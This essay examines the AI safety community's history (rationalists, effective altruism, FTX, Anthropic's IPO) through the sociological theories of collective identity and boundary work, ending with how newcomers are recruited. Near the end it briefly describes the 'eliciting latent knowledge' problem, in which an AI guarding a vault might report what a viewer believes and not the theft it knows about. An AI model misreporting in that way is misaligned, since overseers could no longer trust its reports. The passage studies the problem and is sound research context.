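# Collective identity and boundary work in the AI safety community

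## The communities involved and the events that divided them

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. Technical researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intended (alignment), study what happens inside neural networks (interpretability), or test before release whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon (evaluations). Others work on law and policy, campaign, train newcomers or award grants. These people and the organisations that employ them make up the AI safety community.

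Much of their concern is with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered, but a permanent dictatorship would count even if everyone survived. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used the term in its share prospectus, warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

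The AI safety community has no formal membership. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares belonging to it to being a progressive or a conservative: people belong because they share certain worries, and some of them build AI systems professionally. Frazier, a law professor, thinks a precise definition is impossible, and his own attempt illustrates the difficulty. It includes people who fear that AI will end humanity and people who fear that it will worsen existing social, political or environmental problems. The second description also fits most of the AI ethics community, a separate group with its own conferences and history.

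### Rationalists and effective altruists

The rationalist community formed around blogs. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic mistakes in reasoning and how to correct for them. In 2009 Yudkowsky started a second site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and readers voted posts up or down. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, but within a few years he came to believe that such a system would probably be lethal unless someone first solved the problem of giving it the right goals. The institute took up that problem and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People who came to LessWrong for advice on probability and self-deception therefore also found arguments for worrying about AI there,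 often by the same author.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, began with charitable giving. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, founded Giving What We Can in 2009 and asked its members to pledge a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" came two years later, along with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had already set up GiveWell, which recommends charities based on how much good each dollar does.

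In 2010, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote a guest post on GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that prevented tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the tuberculosis group because he judged an adult's death to be two or three times worse than an infant's, but he later changed his mind. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, retells the episode with distaste, as an example of what is wrong with effective altruism's whole approach. A sympathetic reader would answer that anyone choosing between two charities makes some such comparison, usually without writing it down.

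Effective altruists, whose movement is associated with vaccines and mosquito nets, came to worry about AI partly because of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If people not yet born count as much as people alive today, and there could be very many of them, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction matters enormously. Effective altruists also look for problems that few people work on, since the tenth person on a problem usually adds more than the ten-thousandth, and hardly anyone worked full time on the dangers of AI when Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Many effective altruists reject longtermism and continue to give to global health. Someone who rejects it can still worry about AI if they think dangerous AI is close enough to threaten people already alive.

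By then the rationalists, the effective altruists and the AI safety researchers were in many cases the same people. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had sponsored Overcoming Bias in its early days. Ord worked at the institute, which for years shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In California they met in Berkeley, home to MIRI, a university centre for AI safety led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, from 2021, a shared research office called Constellation. The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, runs on LessWrong's code.

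The money came from few donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and probably still supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed at the time that Amodei, by then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. On their wedding website, which Shultz found, the couple described themselves as "both excited about effective altruism".

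### AI ethics

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates concerned with accountability and with bias, injustice and other harms from AI systems in use. Its founding cases involve software that was already deployed. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Two years later Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

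Buolamwini and Gebru presented that work in New York in February 2018, at the first meeting of what is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Lawyers and social scientists attend it alongside computer scientists. The field's other main conference, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), first met in New Orleans the same month. AIES has always been the more mixed of the two and has included papers on alignment since its early years.

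Both communities want companies to be held accountable for what they release. But they formed around different departments, donors and friendships, and some of their best-known members have argued publicly over which harms deserve attention first.

### The FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly effective altruism's most famous donor. When Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, MacAskill met him and suggested "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the proceeds. Bankman-Fried went into trading and in 2019 founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that made him a billionaire.

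In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year and as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. This was a very large sum for a field as small as AI safety. By the end of June the team had committed about $132 million across more than 260 grants and investments in AI safety, pandemic preparedness, building the EA movement and other causes. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its staff's views on the danger from AI. Separately, Bankman-Fried led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, most of it with FTX money.

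The end came quickly:

- **2 November 2022.** The news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had itself issued. Customers soon began pulling their money out of the exchange.
- **8 November.** FTX stopped paying withdrawals.
- **10 November.** The Future Fund's staff resigned.
- **11 November.** FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive.
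- **12 December.** Police in the Bahamas arrested him.
- **2 November 2023.** A New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, which centred on the billions of dollars of customers' deposits that he had diverted to Alameda.
- **28 March 2024.** Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dates the resignation to the Thursday. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and two colleagues announced it in a signed post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had funded them. Reynolds also quotes them as saying they were "devastated"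 about the grants they had already promised. Some recipients had hired staff or left jobs because of those promises. Others had received the money but might have to return it. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in 2023 to return about $27 million to the bankrupt estate.

The scandal damaged trust within the movement and made it awkward to identify with publicly, but its members did not disperse. Of the five people who signed the resignation, Leopold Aschenbrenner went on to OpenAI and Avital Balwit to Anthropic.

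### The size of the field

AI safety employs few people relative to the attention it gets. In September 2025, one researcher counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, across just over a hundred organisations. The same researcher had put the figure at about 400 in 2022, including 300 technical staff. Technical staff have grown in number by about 21% a year since 2010, with most of the increase after 2020.

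These numbers are rough estimates. The compiler searched for organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the staff of each, often from its website. The list omits people doing relevant work in ordinary university departments, or in Chinese institutes that the search missed. A researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley complained that the list gave it 10 technical staff when it had closer to 18. The list also overcounts in places. It credits a Cambridge institute with 25 people, though a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged, and it includes one technical organisation twice. The apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work since 2022 is probably due in part to broader inclusion, since the list now covers the European Union's AI Office, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Many people would place the last two in AI ethics, so any count of the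 AI safety community depends on where its boundary is drawn.

Still, the order of magnitude is probably right. After looking at staffing in the AI industry, Olson (2026) similarly concluded in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that those working on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Nobody seems to have repeated the full count since 2025, but the number of newcomers has grown substantially. As of spring 2026, organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety fellowships during the year, around twice the number of jobs in the 2025 count, so not all of them will find work in the field.

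### The position in late 2026

The community is small, but it has supplied some of the most powerful people in the AI industry, most clearly at Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the company in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a technology, though some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from AI safety, and many from effective altruism (EA), though the Amodeis decline the EA label. Karnofsky joined in 2025.

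OpenAI's ties to effective altruism weakened sooner. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to the movement. Altman returned within five days, and both women left the board.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public, and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day but had fallen towards $1 trillion by the end of the month. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, several times the number of people counted in the whole AI safety field a year earlier.

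Some of those employees are suddenly very rich, and some have reportedly said that they will give to organisations close to effective altruism. One per cent of a trillion-dollar company would be worth $10 billion, ten times the most that the Future Fund hoped to give away in its first year. So effective altruism, which lost its largest new donor in 2022, may soon gain a group of donors with far more to give, whose wealth depends on Anthropic's stock price. Nolan reports that in the months before the offering, some prominent people in AI safety openly broke with Anthropic and began to describe it as a threat.

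## The two theories: collective identity and boundary work

The people in AI safety who broke with Anthropic in 2026 and the people they denounced came from the same small network of offices, donors and friendships. Two sociological theories apply to quarrels like this. The theory of collective identity comes from research on protest movements and explains how individuals come to think and act as a "we". The theory of boundary work comes from research on science and explains how experts persuade the public to believe them rather than their rivals. Few people who write about the AI safety community use either theory.

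### Why sociologists turned to identity

In the 1970s American sociologists mostly explained protest by interests and resources. They reasoned that plenty of people always have a grievance, so a movement arises when someone finds the money, staff and contacts to organise them. This explained a good deal about how movements operate but much less about who joins them. The economist Mancur Olson had pointed out in 1965 that if protesters win cleaner air, the people who stayed at home breathe it too. A self-interested person should therefore stay at home, unless the organisers reserve some benefit for those who turn up. Yet many people turned up without any such benefit, and a few gave years of their lives while most people with the same stake in the outcome gave nothing.

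Tactics were also hard to explain. Many American groups that opposed nuclear power in the late 1970s acted only by consensus, even when this kept large meetings going for hours. This was an inefficient way to stop a power station, but it makes more sense if the members also cared about being the kind of group that decides things together.

In Western Europe, class could not easily explain the movements for peace, the environment, women's rights and gay rights. They drew supporters from several classes, and many of their demands concerned daily life more than wages. Sociologists called them "new social movements". Johnston, Laraña and Gusfield (1994) thought the name drew attention to real changes in how movements organised, but also encouraged people to write as though each movement were a single object with a fixed nature.

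Alberto Melucci, an Italian sociologist who had done much to popularise the name, shared the worry. In *The Process of Collective Identity* (1995), he complained that researchers either looked for the social conditions that push people into protest or asked individuals about their motives. He argued that no amount of this research could explain how people come to form a group, recognise themselves as part of it and keep it going. Researchers took the movement's existence for granted when they needed to explain it.

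### Identity as a process

Melucci argues that members of a group have to build their unity and keep rebuilding it. He defines collective identity as "an interactive and shared definition" of the group's aims, the ways it could pursue them and the surroundings in which it acts, which he calls ends, means and field. Members rarely agree on all three, so they negotiate, and the group can act only as long as their disagreements don't split it.

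Griggs and Howarth (2002) studied the campaign against a second runway at Manchester Airport, in which well-off villagers joined young environmentalists, some of whom lived in tunnels and tree houses on the site. In Melucci's terms, the two groups shared an immediate end, though the villagers wanted to save their countryside and the environmentalists wanted less flying everywhere. Their means differed, since the villagers trusted lawyers and a public inquiry while the environmentalists occupied the land. They also had to work out whether their opponent was the airport's managers, the councils that owned it, the government or air travel itself.

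For Melucci, a collective identity requires active relationships as well as shared ideas. Members must meet, argue, influence each other and make decisions. They must also have some emotional investment in the group, which is why he thinks an identity is "never entirely negotiable". He rejects the habit of treating feelings as the irrational part of politics, writing that "there is no cognition without feeling and no meaning without emotion."

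Members also can't settle who they are by themselves. Outsiders have to recognise the group as distinct, even if only by opposing it, and members' description of themselves never quite matches outsiders' description of them. Einwohner (2002), also on Oliver's list, found that opponents' claims about animal rights activists affected how the activists saw themselves. In an open conflict, each side denies the other the recognition it demands for itself, and solidarity within each side tends to grow.

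When a crisis strains a movement's collective identity, Melucci expects members to reorganise around new aims or divide their activities into compartments that need not be consistent with each other. In worse cases the movement breaks up, or its members cling to an identity so rigid that nobody can escape it, as in sects and terrorist groups. He gives no rule for predicting which of these will happen, so his theory is a weak basis for forecasts.

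Melucci insists that collective identity is a tool for analysis, not a thing. He regrets the word "identity" because it suggests permanence, and keeps it only because he has no better one. He therefore considers each method of studying a movement useful within its limits, but misleading when researchers mistake its results for the movement itself. Surveys show what individuals think, published statements show what leaders say, and counts of protests show how a group confronts the authorities. A manifesto, for example, may record the outcome of a negotiation that most of the members lost.

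Melucci's critics mostly accept that people construct their groups, but object to what he leaves out. *Nomads of the Present* (Bartholomew and Mayer 1992) argues that earlier theorists reduced movements to politics and that Melucci, in trying to avoid this, reduces them to culture. *Collective Identity and Expressive Forms* (Snow 2001) sees no need to rank the process of forming an identity above the identity that results. Once members have arrived at some version of "we", even a temporary one, allies and enemies respond to it, and it affects the money, friends and tactics available to the group.

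Snow's own definition has two parts: a shared sense of "we", and a sense that "we" can act together. The second part rules out many categories of people. Left-handed people, for example, know they have something in common, but hardly any feel that they should act on it together.

Snow also distinguishes collective identity from social identity, the role or category in which others place a person ("teacher", "mother"), and from personal identity, the traits people regard as distinctive about themselves. A researcher cannot infer one from another, since a teacher may feel no tie to any teachers' movement. Activists try to align these identities through what Snow calls identity work. They use songs, slogans, clothes and private vocabulary, and they tell newcomers stories about old battles and the other side's atrocities. They usually build on existing material, but they can invent much of a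 collective identity. Snow cites the archaeologist Simon James, who concluded that the idea of the ancient Celts of Britain and Ireland as a single people was created in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

### Boundaries, consciousness and negotiation

In *Collective Identity in Social Movement Communities*, Verta Taylor and Nancy Whittier (1992) made this abstract theory usable in fieldwork. They examined lesbian feminism in the United States from the early 1970s onwards. They defined collective identity as a group's shared definition of itself, arising from its members' common interests, experiences and solidarity, and divided it into boundaries, consciousness and negotiation.

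Boundaries separate the group from the people it challenges. Lesbian feminists founded their own bookshops, publishers and music festivals, and many believed that women had better values than men. Consciousness is the members' shared understanding of their situation and its causes. In these communities, women came to see lesbianism as a political stand against male domination as well as a matter of desire. Negotiation is how members contest the majority's view of them, in public campaigns and in daily life. Clothes, hair, language and relationships took on political meaning, and women argued about what a feminist could wear. Oliver describes the communities as an "abeyance structure" for the women's movement, meaning they kept it alive while it could achieve little in politics.

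The scheme also applies to other cases. Kuumba and Ajanaku (1998) found the same three elements in the history of dreadlocks as a political hairstyle. It works less well for people who would rather blend in. According to Ghaziani, Taylor and Stone (2016), LGBT activists have gone back and forth between celebrating their difference from the straight majority and playing it down. Bernstein (1997) connected the choice to the political conditions activists faced. Ghaziani (2011) questions the assumption, which he associates with Taylor and Whittier among others, that the boundary between "us" and "them" always hardens. That assumption fits badly when many gay people are assimilating and gay communities are becoming more diverse. So a blurred boundary does not prove that a group has lost its identity, because its members may have chosen to blur it.

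Sociologists had used collective identity to explain why movements arise, why people join them, which tactics they choose and what they change in the wider culture. In *Collective Identity and Social Movements*, Francesca Polletta and James Jasper (2001) sought to narrow the concept, defining it as an individual's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a broader community, category, practice or institution. The connection may be with people the individual has never met. Collective identity differs from ideology because two people can hold identical opinions while only one feels that the others who hold them are "my people".

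This definition makes identity easier to study, because an interviewer can ask a person about it. But it leaves out the bargaining among members, which is central to Melucci's theory, so a researcher has to study that separately.

### How scientists draw the line around science

Thomas Gieryn, a sociologist at Indiana University, began from the old philosophical problem of how to distinguish science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could in principle refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to the norms of scientists, such as organised scepticism. Later scholars found that each criterion also fitted activities nobody calls science, or failed to fit what scientists actually do. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) observed that people still draw the line every day. For example, schools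 teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics.

Gieryn therefore asked how scientists publicly distinguish science from non-science and what they gain by doing so. He defines boundary work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science to set it apart from another activity, which then looks like non-science. He compares this to the use of a foil in fiction, as when Watson's presence helps readers understand Sherlock Holmes better.

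His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in London. Paid posts for scientists were scarce in Victorian Britain, and two groups stood in the way of more. The churches had great authority over education and what people believed about nature. Engineers had produced steam engines and telegraphs with little apparent help from scientists, which weakened the case for the government to pay for research.

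Tyndall's dispute with the churches was most intense over prayer. British governments used to ask the Church of England for a national day of prayer in a crisis, and such days were held for a cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in the early 1870s, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall supported a proposal to test whether prayer worked by having the country pray for the patients of one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious row. In these arguments Tyndall presented science as useful, based on observable facts, sceptical of authority and free of emotion, and religion as a source of comfort and poetry.

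Tyndall needed a different list of science's features to set it apart from engineering. In Glasgow in 1876, he told an audience that brewers had learned from experience how to make good beer but not why their methods worked, so they could not explain why it sometimes went sour. Science, he said, looked beyond the facts for the unseen laws behind them. He also argued that engineers wanted money while scientists wanted knowledge, and that science no more needed a practical use than Homer's *Iliad* did.

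So Tyndall described science as practical and factual when he compared it with religion, but as pure and theoretical when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn thinks that each description suited its purpose. If science had only industrial uses, ministers could leave industrialists to pay for it, as Gladstone often proposed, but if it also trained the mind, Oxford and Cambridge had a reason to teach it. By 1914 public spending on civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6% of all civil expenditure. Gieryn suggests that Tyndall's arguments helped, though the fact that spending rose after he made them is weak evidence for that. Tyndall also failed to persuade officials on some questions. He spent sixteen years advising the Board of Trade on how to light Britain's lighthouses, and resigned in protest in 1882 after officials preferred the engineers' advice.

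In the Edinburgh dispute over phrenology, both sides claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, that the organ's size shows the faculty's strength, and that an expert can therefore read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their leading advocate in the city, George Combe, was popularly regarded as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. Anatomists at the medical school and their allies among the city's intellectuals set out to end that reputation.

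Combe's critics objected that his religious and political ambitions spoiled his judgement and that his theory was too vague to test. Francis Jeffrey asked why the brain had an organ for the love of children but none for the love of horses. Combe thought the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and claimed it was larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton checked this claim and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He told audiences to look at nature and judge for themselves, and compared his treatment to Galileo's. Hamilton answered that an untrained public could not follow the finer points.

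Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. But physiologists adopted some of the ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder.

Gieryn's third case was a year old when he published. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet armed forces were benefiting from American research, and in August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel issued a report that distinguished basic research in universities, which produces knowledge, from technology, which others make from that knowledge. The panel argued that the Soviet Union had gained mainly through equipment purchases, spying and illegal trade by companies and individuals,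 and very little through open scientific communication, so university research should remain free of restrictions.

The same panel told the government that basic research was essential to American technology and military strength, and hinted that it deserved more money. As Gieryn points out, the two claims are compatible, since basic knowledge can eventually lead to weapons. But the panel distinguished sharply between science and technology when discussing control, and blurred the distinction when discussing funding. Its argument did not settle the matter, and by February 1983 the administration had begun a high-level review of how to control the publication of such papers.

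From these cases Gieryn derives three purposes that boundary work can serve.

- **Expansion.** Members of a field claim ground that another authority holds, as Tyndall did with the churches, or as AI safety researchers do when they describe biased algorithms as one more failure of alignment.
- **Expulsion.** They declare rivals within the field to be outsiders, using words such as "pseudo" and "amateur". The anatomists did this to Combe, and Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres do something like it when they present much of AI safety as the product of an ideology with roots in eugenics. Gieryn's 1983 term was monopolisation.
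- **Protection of autonomy.** They keep outside control away from the field by putting the blame for any harm on people beyond it. The Academy's panel blamed spies and exporters, and William MacAskill said after FTX collapsed that Bankman-Fried, if he had misused customers' money, had abandoned the principles of effective altruism.

Gieryn returned to the subject in *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), with new cases that included cold fusion and the US Congress's debates over whether social science is really science. This time he put more weight on the audience. He argued that scientific claims win or lose credibility after they leave the laboratory, in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms, where people use rough mental maps of what counts as science to decide whom to believe. Across his cases, he found no stable criteria that separate science from non-science. If he is right about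 audiences, a researcher who reads only the scientists' statements can learn what they attempted but not whether anyone believed them.

### Solidarity and credibility

The two theories overlap because both concern boundaries between insiders and outsiders, but the boundaries serve different purposes. In Taylor and Whittier's theory, boundaries help members trust each other and stay committed. Tyndall drew boundaries to impress ministers, universities and the public, and his argument hardly depended on how scientists felt about one another.

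Emotional displays that work among a movement's members can fail with outsiders. Whittier (2001), also on Oliver's list, studied activists who had survived sexual abuse as children. Among themselves, they expressed anger and pride as well as grief. When they made claims to outsiders, they had to show grief and fear and hide their anger and pride. After opponents portrayed them as hysterical, they tried to appear cool and rational.

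A movement may expel people mainly to send a message to the public. *Messages of Exclusion* (Gamson, 1997) examines two expulsions between 1991 and 1994. The Michigan Womyn's Music Festival excluded transgender women, and the International Lesbian and Gay Association expelled the North American Man/Boy Love Association, which advocated sex between men and boys. The second expulsion came after American politicians had used the group's membership to attack the association's new consultative status at the United Nations, which the UN suspended anyway. In both cases the formal exclusions did not match who took part in practice, and Gamson concludes that such internal fights are best understood as public communication. He adds that research on collective identity had focused on how firm boundaries help a group and had neglected how internal conflict helps create them.

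Names cause the same problem. A name helps members find each other and feel that they belong, but if the public dislikes it, it counts against everyone who uses it. This is why people often say "I'm not a feminist, but..." and then endorse most of what feminists want. When enough people do this, those who still use the name are increasingly the ones who care least about public opinion, which probably makes it less attractive to everyone else.

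People also refuse a name because they feel they don't live up to it, not only because it embarrasses them. Chris Bobel (2007), in *I'm Not an Activist, Though I've Done a Lot of It*, interviewed people in the menstrual activism movement, which campaigns against shame about menstruation and against unsafe or wasteful commercial products. Many of them did things that sociologists would call activism but declined to call themselves activists. They thought a real activist was tireless and made great sacrifices, and that they did not measure up to this "perfect standard".

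Bobel's interviews complicate the study of labels because people may avoid a name for different reasons. Some fear what outsiders will think, some feel unworthy of the name, and some disagree with what it stands for. A survey that asked only whether they used the name would not distinguish between them. Boundary work explains why people drop a name in front of an audience, but it does little to explain why someone would decline it among friends out of modesty.

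### What each theory predicts

Neither Melucci nor Gieryn set out a list of tests, but their arguments imply some fairly definite expectations about any community. If members share a collective identity, a researcher should find that:

- members give similar accounts of who "we" are, and newcomers pick up the account through friendships, shared work or shared houses more than through reading alone;
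- among people with the same beliefs and the same stake in the outcome, those who feel part of the group give it more time and money;
- members turn down some effective tactics because "we don't do that", and keep up costly habits that express who they are;
- small matters of vocabulary, dress or diet can start arguments about who really belongs;
- criticism from outsiders changes how members describe themselves;
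- a scandal sets off an argument among the members about what the group stands for, and then new aims, separate compartments, a split or a more rigid identity.

If people are doing boundary work, the researcher should find that:

- the same speakers credit their field with different qualities depending on the rival they face;
- they draw the line more sharply when money, jobs or influence over policy is at stake, and let it blur when they gain from doing so;
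- they try hardest to exclude close neighbours who claim the same title, because a distant critic does little harm to their credentials;
- after a disaster they tell the public that its cause lay outside the field;
- the people they exclude answer with a rival definition of the field, as Combe did.

Both theories predict a burst of talk after a scandal, but they differ on its audience. Members repairing a collective identity will argue with each other at length, often where outsiders seldom look, and will continue after press coverage ends. Boundary work needs an audience with something to give or withhold, such as a legislature, a donor or a newspaper. A public internet forum complicates this distinction because people there can address their friends and the press in the same post.

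### Objections to the theories

Explanations based on collective identity can be circular. If a sociologist says people joined a movement because they identified with it, and the evidence that they identified is that they joined, the claim can't be proved wrong and so explains nothing. Snow warns against the related mistake of describing a group's identity and assuming that its individual members share it. Melucci himself concedes that the concept "cannot explain everything".

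The remedy is to measure identification separately from participation, preferably beforehand. Researchers could ask people how close they feel to a group, wait a year or two, and see who has joined, donated or changed jobs. If those who felt close did more than others with the same opinions and interests, identity helps explain participation. If the feeling appears only after people have joined, it is a result of taking part. Snow reports that researchers repeatedly find collective action producing collective identities.

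Friendship is harder to rule out. A person may go to meetings because her housemates go, and would have gone to different meetings if she had lived with other people. It would help to know what such people do after they move to another city.

The usual objection to the theory of boundary work is that it attributes to strategy what may be honest disagreement. Gieryn anticipated this objection and denied that Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel had acted in bad faith. Science really is both pure and applied, and both theoretical and empirical, so scientists can describe their work in several true ways, and their interests guide which description they offer in public. He argues that we could treat these descriptions as mere inventions only if we imagined a very gullible public and very cynical scientists.

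That is a good defence of the scientists' sincerity, but it does not answer the whole objection. The anatomists had careers to protect, and they were also right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. Explaining Combe's defeat by their careers alone would leave out the best reason for keeping phrenology out of medical schools. Gieryn can set the truth of phrenology aside because he is asking how the public boundary came about, but this does not show that the truth made no difference to where the boundary fell.

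To tell interest from honest disagreement, it helps to find cases where the two would lead people to act differently. If people redraw a line when their funding or reputation changes but the evidence doesn't, interest is the better explanation. If they keep to a line despite losing grants or jobs over it, or give it up after losing an argument, they probably mean what they say. Private letters and messages also help, because someone who honestly disagrees with a rival will give friends much the same reasons as reporters, allowing for some simplification. It is also some evidence of honest disagreement if experts with no stake in the dispute draw the line in the same place, or if the critics can name a finding that would change their minds.

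None of these tests is decisive. Sincere people more easily notice the arguments that suit them, so a person can be honest and still be swayed by self-interest. Sacrifices are also hard to interpret, because people care about more than money. A scientist who resigns in protest gives up a salary but may gain the admiration of everyone whose opinion she values.

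## Fieldwork and interviews on how people become members

No one seems to have followed newcomers to AI safety for a few years, from the first blog post they read to their first job or their decision to leave. This would be the best way to study the community's shared identity if members learn it mostly from one another. Researchers have instead looked at what newcomers read, asked established members about their views, and tried to find out what went wrong in a few small groups at the community's edge.

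### What newcomers learn

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Ahmed, Jazwinska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), is probably the most detailed account of recruitment. Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a network that shares values and ways of producing and judging knowledge. The related phrase "epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared how particle physicists and molecular biologists decide what counts as a result.

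Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had often met members of the AI safety community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where they were close-knit but marginal. In 2022 she wanted to see what Sam Bankman-Fried's money would do for them. She and her colleagues started with the FTX Future Fund's grants and settled on four areas where people enter the field or produce its knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

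Many newcomers start with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose advisers rank problems by importance, tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness. A student who learns to compare careers this way picks up the vocabulary and the habit of asking what one more person would add. The organisation's job board shows which employers its staff consider worth joining. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, Ahmed recalls the argument that AI safety was neglected because everybody worked on ethics and nobody on existential risk. She thinks the field has since attracted too much money for anyone to make that argument.

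Newcomers learn from the forums whom to trust. LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of users whose posts have scored well. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient for admission.

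Much of the slang comes from forecasting. Members ask about each other's "timelines" (when they expect AI to match humans at most work) and "p(doom)" (the probability they assign to catastrophe). In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using several biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. She then estimated when somebody could afford it. Members argued about her inputs for years. A newcomer who wanted to join in had to learn how she had reached her estimate, and in doing so found out which forecasters the others took seriously. The slang has also spread outside the community. Hendrix mentions that Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room asking for people's p(doom) at one of his forums on AI policy.

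Research papers can also recruit people. *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out open problems for mathematicians, encourages them to pick one "whose language already feels like home", and lists mentoring programmes, institutes, conferences and funders. It also points readers to a collection of computer-checked proofs that includes verdicts on submitted solutions, so a mathematician without contacts in the field can show that a solution is correct.

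Most AI safety research has no such test. Ahmed describes people posting work on forums without peer review and quickly building on each other's posts. One reason is the delay in publishing at conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared this to three years in other fields. But the work may never be checked independently. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external stress test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded this pilot sample alone and had no comparison group from ordinary machine learning, where researchers also seldom replicate each other's work. The result therefore suggests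 that readers of alignment papers rely heavily on trust, but not that they do so more than readers of other machine learning papers.

Prize competitions teach people to reason in a particular format. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, offered prizes for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge". Its standard example is an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. The camera still shows the diamond, but the AI may have internal information that a thief has taken it and put a picture in front of the lens. The problem is to train the AI to report the theft instead of whatever a person watching the screen would believe. Entrants had to read a very long report, propose a training method and then look for cases where it would fail. The centre received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Entrants to the Future Fund's contest later that year had to argue against probabilities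 its staff had published.

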